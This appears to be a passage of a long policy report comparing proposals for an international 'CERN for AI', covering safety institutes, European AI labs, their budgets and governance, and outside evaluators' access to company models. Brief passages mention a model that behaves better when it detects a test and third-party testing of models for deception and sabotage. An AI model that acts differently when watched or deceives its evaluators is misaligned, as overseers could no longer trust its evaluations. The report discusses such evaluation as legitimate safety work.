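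CERN has about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data from the LHC and long experience of huge-scale computing, yet it wanted a company's help to train a large model. Pierini said Mistral was the only European company at the necessary level, but its annualised revenue was about $400 million around the start of 2026, less than 2% of OpenAI's. Sascha Caron, a Dutch physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, argued that week that Europe must invest quickly and heavily in its own AI infrastructure to stay at the forefront of science, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.

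The agreement is weak evidence that public institutes cannot build frontier models. CERN recruits people to run accelerators and has always bought specialised technology from companies, while a new AI institute would from the start hire people who train models. FLARE would also be a physics tool, much smaller than the frontier models of 2026. So far there is only a statement of intent, so nobody knows whether the partnership will work. If it produces a model that all physicists can use, as CERN hopes, other public laboratories could copy the arrangement, supplying the data and the scientific problem while a company helps with the training.

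### Decisions by consensus

CERN's Council has time to look for consensus because it plans machines that will run for decades. AI companies change their plans much faster. Fitzgerald reports that between July and October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion and Meta raised the minimum it planned to spend by the same amount. Each change was more than twice CERN's annual income. If 25 governments took two years to agree on a cluster, the chips they had chosen might be out of date before the cluster was running.

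Member governments could approve several years of funding at once and leave purchases, including chips, to a director, much as CERN's members leave the details to its director. Governments would find it easier to give up control of a research laboratory than of a developer whose models could affect their economies and armies.

### Why study risks internationally?

Frazier starts from what he calls a research-regulation cycle. Researchers identify a technology's risks, officials turn their findings into rules, and governments then pay for research on the questions that remain. In car safety, his example, experts study accident reports and design crash tests, regulators update their standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. A core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs the tests at one American institute. This system took decades to develop, and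 Frazier wants research on AI to start before accidents force it.

Such research needs steady funding, experts and independence, and he argues that national bodies will usually lack at least one. He examines two proposals. A research cloud in California would have taken private donations and served businesses. The other proposal was for a national resource with a start-up budget of $2.6 billion, and its planners spoke of preserving American dominance. An international institute could draw on more budgets and recruit from more countries. It would also have less reason to protect one country's industry or keep its methods secret.

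Frazier uses an American plan for a $5 billion collider to show that even a rich country struggles to pay for big science alone. The House of Representatives voted in 1992 to stop funding it, when CERN was working on a similar machine for about an eighth of the cost. The collider is an awkward precedent for AI, because American companies now spend far more than $5 billion on AI every week. His point about independence is stronger, because more private spending does not make a company's research on its own products more impartial.

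CERN also had political advantages that an AI institute would lack. Its founders were neighbours with similar values, at a time when governments were unusually willing to create international organisations. Several founders later closed their national particle physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. Frazier doubts that governments would do this for AI, because many of them want to lead the field themselves. Even allies limit their cooperation, and he notes that American law bars Japanese nationals from sensitive research sponsored by the United States. Jones observes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

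It would also be harder to agree on what the institute should do. Physicists broadly agree on what a collider is for, even if they may argue about the size of the next one. An AI institute might only test models that companies submitted, or it might also try to make them safer. Some risks depend on values and social conditions, and Jones warns that some may appear only after people start using a system, so a central laboratory could easily miss them.

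Frazier therefore prefers to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research and produces reports that governments help approve. This approach is cheap and gives governments a stake in the conclusions. Drafts of the panel's fifth assessment received more than 142,000 comments. But the IPCC relies on volunteers and usually takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, and it lost nearly half its operating budget when the United States withdrew support in 2017. Frazier accepts that an AI panel would need to work faster and have more reliable funding.

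Frazier says that research on AI's risks should be international because data, compute and experts are so expensive. That reason applies less well to a panel that reviews other people's research, since it needs little compute and does no experiments. If companies do most of the work on the newest models, the panel can review only what they choose to publish. It would be easier to set up than a laboratory, but it would not fill the gap in independent research that Frazier describes.

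### Which features carry over

A public AI research laboratory could copy most of how CERN operates. Member countries could contribute according to national income, visiting researchers could stay employed by their home institutions, and the laboratory could publish nearly everything. The main change would be to budget for new chips every few years.

CERN's most useful features for a safety institute are its independence from any one government and its ban on military work. Members could add a ban on commercial research, and the institute could also adopt CERN's user system. It would need stricter publication rules than CERN's and a right to examine companies' models. CERN has never needed a similar right because it builds its own accelerators.

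A public frontier developer would have less to learn from CERN. Sharing the cost makes sense, but the developer would need a large permanent staff, quick decisions, tight security and an agreement about profits, so it would look more like a company owned by several governments.

CERN offers even less guidance for a monopoly institute, because it has never had the power to stop anyone else from building a collider. A monopoly institute could still copy CERN's practice of hosting competing teams, such as ATLAS and CMS.

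## What would a shared institute do, and who would run it?

Three proposals describe a shared institute in enough detail to compare. Stanford University proposes a research centre on an American campus, open to a few allied countries. The Centre for Future Generations wants a European organisation that trains its own large models. Ho and colleagues outline an institute that would do only safety research, on models built by companies. They also describe a partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI.

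### A research centre at an American university

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the United States set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute with close allies. The commission wanted Congress to fund the institute and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, to lead the effort. Zhang and colleagues turned the recommendation into a blueprint the following year. One of them, Christie Lawrence, had worked on the original idea at the commission.

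The institute would run a laboratory and host visiting researchers. Some of its staff would do basic research, such as finding ways for models to learn from much less data. Others would work on applications like earthquake prediction or cheaper medical diagnosis. The laboratory would also study AI governance, including how AI systems fit with laws, audits, privacy rules and government purchasing, so it would employ lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. At its conferences, member countries would try to agree on norms for using AI, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be among its most important contributions. The institute would not make or enforce rules, but it would try to hire some of the same people as the bodies that do.

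Zhang and colleagues prefer to base the institute at a university because building a new centre could take years. A university already has laboratories, administrators and experts in many subjects. It would hire the permanent staff and manage the money, while researchers rented computing power from commercial providers until the institute could afford its own. Zhang and colleagues are not entirely neutral on this point, because their paper came from Stanford, which would be an obvious candidate to host the institute.

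They compare three American ways of paying for research:

- **A cooperative agreement** is similar to a grant, but the agency stays closely involved. NSF can arrange one fairly quickly, and the research is usually unclassified, so foreign scientists can join without American security clearances. The sums are small. NSF used such agreements to set up 18 national AI institutes in 2020 and 2021, each with up to $4 million a year for five years.
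- **A federally funded research and development centre** can receive far more. One of them, the SLAC accelerator laboratory at Stanford, received $1.73 billion over five years, more than 80 times the maximum for one of the AI institutes. These centres take longer to set up, and their main client is always the US government, which is awkward for an institute that several countries are supposed to share.
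- **An endowment** lets governments pay once and live off the interest, as the United States and Israel have done since the 1970s. One of their joint foundations says its biggest difficulty is the rising cost of research, because nobody has added to its endowment since 1984.

Zhang and colleagues would start the institute under a cooperative agreement and perhaps convert it into a federally funded centre once it was well established. They give no total budget but say they have in mind a project smaller than CERN. The United States would pay the start-up costs, and members would then contribute money, hardware, data or staff according to their means.

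Only "like-minded" states, those committed to democratic values, could join. The US government would pick a small first group, because negotiating with many countries at once would be slow. Zhang and colleagues mention nine countries that the US already works with closely, including Canada, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. They advise choosing partners for their commitment to the institute, even if some lack expertise in a particular field. A founding agreement would set the rules on data sharing, intellectual property and security, so that each project would not have to negotiate its own.

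A governing body of members' representatives would set broad priorities and decide whom to admit. It would have no say over individual projects, which an independent academic committee would choose by competition. CERN divides these responsibilities in much the same way. But the United States would have more power than any CERN member has, since it would host the institute, choose its first partners and probably appoint the chair. Zhang and colleagues say they want to reinforce American leadership in AI, so a government that wanted to depend less on American technology would have little reason to help fund the institute.

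Their evidence that international research is better is fairly weak. They cite a Georgetown University study of papers from nine countries and the EU between 2010 and 2019, which found that papers with authors from several countries were more likely to become highly cited, and that those with authors from four or more did best. But this may be because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily. In 2023 Ho and colleagues described the American plan as still exploratory.

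### A European developer of trustworthy AI

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a much larger organisation. Juijn and colleagues (2024) set out its size and main parts. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) worked out how it would choose its research and who would control it.

The institute's mission would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, which the think tank considers an unsolved scientific problem. Juijn and colleagues argue that companies mostly copy one another's methods and avoid approaches that might fail, so they propose that the institute pursue three to ten neglected approaches at once. One is designing systems that can be mathematically proved to stay within set limits. Another is mechanistic interpretability, where further progress requires a lot of computing power.

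The 2025 blueprint divides the work into foundational research, scaling up promising methods, applications and hardware. Foundational research would get at least 25% of computing power and staff spending, because managers might otherwise drift towards quick results. That is a modest guarantee for an institute whose main purpose is trustworthiness, since its leaders could use the other 75% to train large models and develop products such as software that manages electricity grids.

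### What the money would buy

Juijn and colleagues' detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

The staff budget would pay for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year, more than twice what a staff post costs CERN. At these salaries, the institute could compete with companies for staff. The energy figure looks too high, since the report's own assumptions about power and prices give about €0.9 billion, but correcting it would lower the total by only 2%.

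Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips because they thought that number would match the leading companies by 2026. Company spending has since far outgrown that estimate, so the same money would buy Europe a very large public laboratory, but probably not one at the frontier. The think tank also estimates that the chips would need replacing after about four years.

Petropoulos and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built competitive models with relatively few resources. They also say that the institute need not work at the frontier from the start. DeepSeek's success shows that good ideas can partly make up for a lack of money. But richer companies can adopt the same ideas, so its example is a poor basis for setting the institute's budget.

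They expect the EU and national governments to provide most of the initial money and companies to provide some. Later the institute could license its models and rent out spare computing power. Juijn and colleagues had also considered joint EU borrowing, because they thought it unrealistic to find the whole sum in the existing EU budget.

### Programme directors and secure teams

The blueprint borrows its way of choosing research from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), a US defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. The agency employs few researchers itself. It hires programme directors, gives each an ambitious problem and lets them pay whichever universities and companies can help. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended this approach in his 2024 report on Europe's economy.

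At the European institute, a prospective programme director would spend three months refining a proposal with a panel of independent experts. If the institute's leaders approved it, the programme would run for five to seven years. The director could award grants and choose partners without asking permission each time, but would have to report at agreed milestones. Petropoulos and colleagues expect many programmes to fail, but they think the institute would be worthwhile even if only one in ten succeeded, provided the successes were important enough.

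This suits research that many teams can do separately, but training a large model takes one team that works together for years. Other work is too sensitive to share widely. A program that finds software security flaws, for example, can help attackers as well as defenders. The institute would therefore have its own teams for such projects, often in secure buildings with very few outside partners.

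Security would have two tiers. Juijn and colleagues use a scale from RAND, an American think tank, that runs from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which might stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Open research would need level 1 or 2, and sensitive work level 3 or 4. Although the institute would mainly build AI, its secure tier would also include a governance unit, modelled partly on the UK's AI Safety Institute, that assessed the risks of AI models and warned the relevant authorities.

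The two-track structure also has a political use. Juijn and colleagues want the researchers in one city, because talent is scarce and people learn from colleagues nearby. They want the chips on one to five campuses with plenty of space and clean power. Most member countries would host neither, but under the 2025 blueprint they could still host ARPA-style programmes at their own universities.

It is too early to know whether European copies of ARPA work. Britain founded its version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in 2023, and Germany's SPRIN-D gained similar freedom only at the end of that year. DARPA became less effective as its bureaucracy grew, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. An institute that answered to some thirty governments would struggle to avoid the same problem.

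### Who would control the European institute

A board of political representatives, one from each member country, would have the final say. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists on this board because they expect governments to seek influence anyway and would rather they did so openly. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about training and releasing models. The executive director would choose the other directors and manage daily work.

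A country's vote would depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Weighted voting would reassure the countries that paid the most, but it would protect smaller members less than CERN's rule of one vote per country.

Two independent boards would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the institute was still doing what its founders intended, and would publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of outside experts, would advise on training and releasing larger models, and would audit the institute's safety rules. Neither board could overrule the member governments, so ministers could release a risky model for economic reasons even if the experts warned against it.

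The blueprint also calls for a plan that defines in advance when controls must become stricter. For instance, if a model reached a certain level of skill in synthetic biology, the institute might have to vet more staff or get extra approval before a release. Its leaders would then have rules to follow in an emergency.

The founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later as partial members, which would pay less and have access only to less sensitive research. Companies could fund and join programmes but would only advise on how the institute is run. The board could expel a member or suspend its vote, for example for passing on technology without permission.

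The institute would publish its models' weights at first, license them to vetted companies once publishing became too risky, and offer only online access to the most dangerous models. At that stage it would need a product team and would run much the same business as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the institute as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. A treaty like CERN's could take years, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. However, the EU's auditors found that EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36, partly because specialised experts were hard to find. Petropoulos and colleagues say that EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules that a new body could avoid. The new body would still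 have to hire more than 80 times as many people, in a field where companies pay very well.

### An institute for safety research only

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would leave model building to companies and study their models under agreements with them. It would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power. Its researchers would look for dangerous abilities, develop training methods that make models more reliable, and work out how companies could release models safely.

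Ho and colleagues give two main reasons for a shared institute. Companies may neglect research whose benefits go mostly to others, and a famous institute with excellent equipment might attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else, although it might also draw some safety researchers away from AI companies.

The proposal models the Project on CERN and ITER but doesn't require it to be an organisation of governments. Companies and civil society groups would take part too, because they have much of the expertise. Under the proposal, the first backers would probably include governments already worried about AI's risks, such as those of the United States and the United Kingdom. More countries would join later, so that developers and regulators around the world would take the results seriously. The Project would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own or cheaply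 license any inventions with commercial value.

This sketch gives no budget, staff numbers or voting rules. The Project would be cheaper than a frontier developer and would not compete to build more capable models. But it would depend on companies for access to the frontier models it most needed to study.

### Why access to models is so difficult

Ho and colleagues see three ways a company could lose control of a model it let the Project study. A researcher could copy the weights. Someone could cheaply train an imitation on the model's answers, without access to the weights. Or a researcher could learn enough about the model's design and training to build another one. In any of these cases, the company could lose a valuable lead over its competitors, and more people could get hold of a dangerous model.

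Broad membership would make the Project's findings credible, but it would also give more people access, which would make companies less willing to cooperate. Ho and colleagues suggest admitting fewer members, dividing information so that few people see all of it, and designing internal reviews that let other scientists check results without exposing secrets. These measures might satisfy a company, but they would make the Project less like CERN. Five of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI when they wrote it, one of them as a contractor, so they knew the companies' concerns first-hand and may have shared them.

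Some research needs much less access to a model than other research, and each further level of access is harder for a company to grant. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves better when it detects a test. She can compare its answers in obvious tests and in realistic tasks through an ordinary online interface. To find out what inside the model causes the difference, she needs the weights. To find out when the behaviour first appeared, she also needs checkpoints, which are copies the company saved at different stages of training.

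Ho and colleagues think online access is enough to develop many safety tests. Interpretability research needs model weights, but those of older models may be enough. Researchers can also download the published weights of many capable models. What they learn from these models may not hold for the newest systems, which governments most want to understand.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023, it was unclear how much companies would let outsiders see. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more access in stages. OpenAI has let independent testers examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to deceive people, carry out cyberattacks and work alone for long periods. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage in July 2026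 and compared it with pre-release checkpoints.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, has also examined the companies themselves. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave it even deeper access, sharing their most capable internal models and the raw text in which those models reason before they answer. But METR could publish non-public information only if the companies approved.

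In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

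These agreements make the AI Safety Project look more feasible than it did in 2023. They show that at least two leading companies will let a few outsiders see a great deal and publish criticism. They also suggest that sending researchers to the model and leaving the weights on the company's computers could reduce the risk of theft. A visitor could still remember a trade secret, but stealing a frontier model would be much harder. METR, which now works inside both companies, may also be able to compare them.

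METR's experience shows why it is safer to leave the weights where they are. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. An institute that stored copies of several companies' best models would attract more capable thieves.

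An international institute would still be asking for much more access than METR has received. Anthropic admitted six people from one organisation, and companies may be reluctant to admit even a few dozen researchers from many countries whose employer answers to all those governments. METR's agreements are also voluntary, so it depends on the company's continued cooperation, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers.

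An evaluator mainly judges whether a model or a company's precautions are good enough, while the Project's researchers would also want to run long experiments, such as retraining a model in ten different ways to see which version was safest. On a frontier model this could take a large amount of the company's computing power, which the company might not provide even to researchers with employee-like access.

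The agreements also weaken one argument for a new institute, because some outside scrutiny can now happen without it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a tiny fraction of what Europe's frontier developer would cost. A Safety Project founded now could leave most testing to such groups and use its computing power for long-term research. Most of its scientists could work on older or downloadable models, while a small team inside the companies checked whether the results held for the newest ones.

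### A partnership to share access

The Frontier AI Collaborative, another institution that Ho and colleagues consider, would help countries that can't afford to develop advanced AI. It could train its own models or buy access from existing developers, much as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of poorer countries. It might pay for models that work well in neglected languages, or charge poorer countries less.

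Governments could also use membership as a reward, giving a country access to the Collaborative's models only if it agreed to regulate AI more strictly or to limit military uses. But a model useful enough to be a good reward may also be dangerous if misused. Access alone would not help much in places without reliable internet or trained people. Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative would be a better use of money than other development aid.

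### How the designs compare

| | Stanford's institute | European developer | AI Safety Project | Frontier AI Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic, applied and governance research | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and applications | Safety research | Wider access to advanced AI |
| Members | United States and like-minded states | European states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada at first | Governments, companies and civil society groups | Governments and companies |
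| Money | No total given; United States pays to start it | €30–35 billion over three years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Control | Members set priorities; a university runs it | Board of governments with partly weighted votes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Openness | Mostly open, with screening of researchers | Open and secure tiers | Published findings, restricted access to models | Access depends on risk and perhaps on members' promises |
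| Staff needed | Permanent university staff and visitors; no number | About 3,000 | Leading AI and safety researchers, and engineers; no number | Experts in development aid and training; AI developers if it builds models |

Some of these institutions could be combined. Ho and colleagues expect that the Collaborative would do safety research anyway and could take on the Project's work if it had more money. That would give safety researchers a model of their own to study, but they would work for an organisation with a product to distribute, as safety researchers at AI companies do.

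Stanford's institute would be the easiest to staff, because many of its researchers could visit for a few months and keep their jobs at home. The European developer would need thousands of permanent employees. Juijn and colleagues' cost estimate does not break down the 3,000 employees by occupation, so it is unclear how many would be AI researchers and how many would build and run data centres.

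## What has Europe set up so far?

By December 2026 European governments had launched three projects that each resemble part of a CERN for AI. RAISE is a programme that links existing university groups. The AI gigafactories are very large computing centres, and the EU is still choosing who will build them. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a new laboratory that should open in 2027.

### One hub or many sites

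Two groups of scientists put forward rival plans in 2018. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data, proposed the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). They worried that American companies were hiring Europe's best people, and their open letter called for major new laboratories in a handful of countries. The other plan, CLAIRE, covered all of AI, including robotics and older methods based on logic, and included a central hub for its network.

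No government built CLAIRE's hub. ELLIS grew by recognising groups at existing universities, and by late 2025 it had 43 sites in 16 countries and a shared programme for doctoral students and postdocs. ELLIS argues that each unit brings leading scientists together in one place, with enough expertise, equipment and mentoring. Supporters of a single hub make much the same argument for bringing scientists together, but they think 43 sites are too many.

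A hub is better for training large models. Its single employer can also move people from a failed project to a promising one, and secrets are easier to protect on one site. But every member country would like to host the hub. A network avoids that quarrel, lets researchers stay near their students and families, and can start work as soon as somebody funds joint projects. But its researchers still answer to different universities, and a modest budget split across sites buys very little at any one of them.

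The European Commission has mostly backed research networks. After calling for a "lighthouse centre" in 2020, it gave about €50 million to several of them, some led by people from ELLIS and CLAIRE. In April 2024 its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a panel of independent scientists, proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give scientists in every field computing power, cloud storage, carefully prepared datasets and training. The advisers worried that a few companies controlled the best AI tools and that scientists could not properly inspect them.

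EDIRAS was mainly a plan to help chemists, doctors and climate scientists use AI, whereas CLAIRE and ELLIS focused more on improving AI itself. A network suits EDIRAS's purpose well because chemists need access to a powerful computer much more than they need to work alongside the people who run it.

### RAISE

The Commission adopted much of the advisers' plan under another name. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), RAISE is a "virtual institute" with no campus that will support both AI development and the use of AI in science. The pilot phase began in Copenhagen in November 2025. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* puts the pilot's budget at €107 million from Horizon Europe. Another €600 million from the same programme will buy researchers computing time at the gigafactories.

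A year later the Commission held a competition to choose a group of laboratories to try out the virtual institute. The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), which grew partly out of ELLIS, won. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) lists 33 partner institutions and 21 supporting ones in 17 countries, led by the University of Copenhagen. They include eight of Europe's ten best AI research centres, according to one ranking of computer science departments. ELAI will begin work on 1 January 2027, once the partners have signed the grant agreement. Its research topics include safety and security.

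The Commission is giving ELAI €17 million over five years. Split equally among the 33 partners, that would be about €100,000 a year each, roughly what CERN spends on one of its fellows. It could pay for meetings, exchanges and some doctoral students, but ELAI's professors will rely on their universities for salaries and on other grants for most of their research. CERN's users are funded in the same way, but CERN also provides them with a collider.

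ELAI is more open to outsiders than some of its supporters may have feared. Its partners include Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, and it has members in Canada and Japan. A network can add a foreign university without giving it a share of a building or a vote on an expensive machine.

In October 2026 the Commission also began asking companies and foundations for models, computing time, software and data. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first to respond. Donors must show that they will support science beyond their direct commercial interests. A week earlier, according to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia, Google, AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised $2.4 billion in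 AI credits to the Genesis Mission, an American programme for AI in government research. Credits let researchers use a company's products, so they cost the company less than their face value and may tie scientists to its tools.

Europe's dependence on foreign AI is the main complaint in the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, which the think tank sent to the Commission while the Commission was planning its programme for AI in science. The response argues that scientists are slow to adopt AI partly because Europe lacks trustworthy AI of its own. RAISE may help a cancer researcher use a model from California, but its €107 million is far too little to build a competing one.

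### The gigafactories

The gigafactories are supposed to provide the computing power. When von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, the Commission had in mind sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, several times more than Europe's largest public supercomputers had. The EU opened bidding on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites at a total cost of €30 billion.

Only about €1 billion of that money had been committed when the call opened, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The EU expects private investors to pay for much of the rest, and they will want customers who can pay commercial prices. Stan also points out that the chips will be American. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries, so owning the buildings gives Europe only limited independence.

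A gigafactory is closer to CERN's accelerator than to CERN as a whole, because it provides the machine without a scientific programme. Companies and researchers will rent computing time and decide for themselves how to use it. The Commission's €600 million should secure some of that time for scientists, but it is only 2% of the planned investment.

### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI comes closest to a laboratory in the ordinary sense. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. It will be a non-profit and practise open science. The French president's office says in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) that the laboratory will focus on research that is "too long-term for private venture capital alone" but needs more computing power and engineering than universities have.

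EFAI appears to be a renamed version of the European Frontier AI Initiative, a plan by France, Germany and the Commission with the same initials and a similar design. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations expected that project to start in the first quarter of 2026 as the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February. Telecompaper now gives the expected start as the second quarter of 2027, about a year later than originally planned.

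The new name may also reflect a change of ambition. The founders of the earlier project wanted models that "push the frontiers of AI", while the Élysée presents EFAI's research as going beyond large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bertuzzi lists four early priorities:

- reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error
- agents, which carry out long tasks on their own
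- physical AI, such as the software that controls robots
- world models, which predict how a scene will change when something moves or acts in it

Companies are working on all four, so EFAI can't count on having any of these fields to itself. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD bet $8.2 billion on the virtual worlds of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026). EFAI's founding partners, which include AMD, have promised it €800 million in total.

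Several European schemes have similar names or aims. The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative is an effort to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance, according to OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026). Under nearly the same name, CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* lists a 2027 research grant for training a frontier model that uses little computing power. Germany is also funding a competition called Next Frontier AI. *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, from the German innovation agency SPRIND, invites up to ten teams to compete for up to €25 million each. After two years, up to three will remain, and SPRIND will help each raise up to €1 billion to found a company or laboratory. The German government has set aside €125 million, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026).

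SPRIND's contest is a cheap way to test several ideas before anybody spends a billion on one of them. EFAI's backers are putting more money into a single organisation from the start. Germany supports both, which is sensible while nobody knows which works better. But the contest's winners will probably want to hire the same people as EFAI.

### What EFAI's money and chips could do

EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of it over five years, and the two that the Élysée names are AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and one GPU-hour is one of those chips working for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the offer is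 equivalent to about 11,400 chips that never stop:

*100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 GPUs*

| Computing resource | Approximate number of AI chips |
|---|---|
| EFAI's planned allocation | 11,400 |
| JUPITER, a German public supercomputer | 24,000 |
| One planned gigafactory | 100,000 |
| Centre for Future Generations' proposed developer | 400,000 |
| Google chips Anthropic may use under a 2025 agreement | Up to 1 million |

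These chips differ in speed, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. The think tank proposed 200,000 "superchips", each containing two GPUs.

One large training run shows what EFAI's allocation could achieve. Suppose the laboratory used a whole year's hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that came out in 2022. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and engineers typically get about 40% of that when they train a large model:

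*100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

That is about seven times what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, but less than a third of their estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Newer chips would more than double EFAI's total, but a single training run would still use all of the laboratory's computing time for a year. The hours would probably be spread over supercomputers in several countries, in which case EFAI could not combine them efficiently in one run.

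The allocation is generous for other kinds of research. A month-long experiment on 500 chips would use only 0.4% of the annual total, so dozens of teams could test new methods on medium-sized models. Each team would have more computing power than most university groups could hope for. EFAI's plan to look beyond large language models therefore fits its resources better than the older plan to compete at the frontier.

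If EFAI's €1 billion in cash lasts five years, it will have about €200 million a year, roughly a seventh of CERN's income. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's tally, five American technology companies plan to spend about as much in half a day as EFAI will in five years. The Centre for Future Generations wanted €30 billion to €35 billion over three years for a European frontier developer, which is at least 30 times EFAI's cash budget. The think tank also cites an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and says the cost of developing one rises 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, if a model cost €200 million in 2027, its successor in 2029 would cost about €2.5 billion.

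The 100 million hours of free computing time would still be worth €200 million a year at €2 an hour, which is close to what many cloud providers charged for an H100 in 2025. This would double EFAI's effective budget and leave most of the cash for people. But the countries have so far said only that they plan to provide the hours, and scientists in other fields want time on the same machines.

### Leaders and staff

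The Centre for Future Generations wants the laboratory's leaders to have built a research institute quickly and to be able to keep politicians' support. It suggests Matt Clifford, who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, as a partial model. Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). In November he and other Polish scientists and business leaders had urged the EU to invest more in AI, as reported in Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI*.

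If EFAI spent half of its €200 million annual budget on staff, it could employ about 200 people at the €500,000 average that Juijn and colleagues assumed for a European developer, or a little over 400 at CERN's average cost for a staff post. Either way, it would be much smaller than CERN, but a few hundred AI researchers and engineers is a large group by European standards.

The Élysée says EFAI should help keep leading AI researchers in Europe. The earlier Franco-German plan promised competitive salaries, scientific freedom and good access to computing. This might bring some Europeans back from American companies, but people already in Europe would be easier to recruit. Many of them work at ELLIS sites, so EFAI might weaken the universities that ELAI is trying to connect. The founders also hope that EFAI's research will lead to new companies. If it does, some of the best staff will leave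 to run those companies, and EFAI will have to replace them.

### How far EFAI follows CERN

EFAI's founders plan to make it a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022 for digital projects shared by at least three member states. The Commission approves an EDIC's statutes, and an assembly of members then controls the consortium and appoints a director. Other EU countries can join later, on fair terms. Non-EU countries and private organisations may take part, but EU member states must hold a majority of the votes.

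This is a little like CERN's Council and Director-General. But an EDIC needs only a Commission decision instead of a treaty, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approvals for EFAI. Petropoulos and colleagues preferred a Joint Undertaking, in which the Commission would be a full partner, because they thought it would be accountable and flexible. An EDIC belongs more to its member countries than a Joint Undertaking does, which suits a project that only seven of the EU's 27 members have started.

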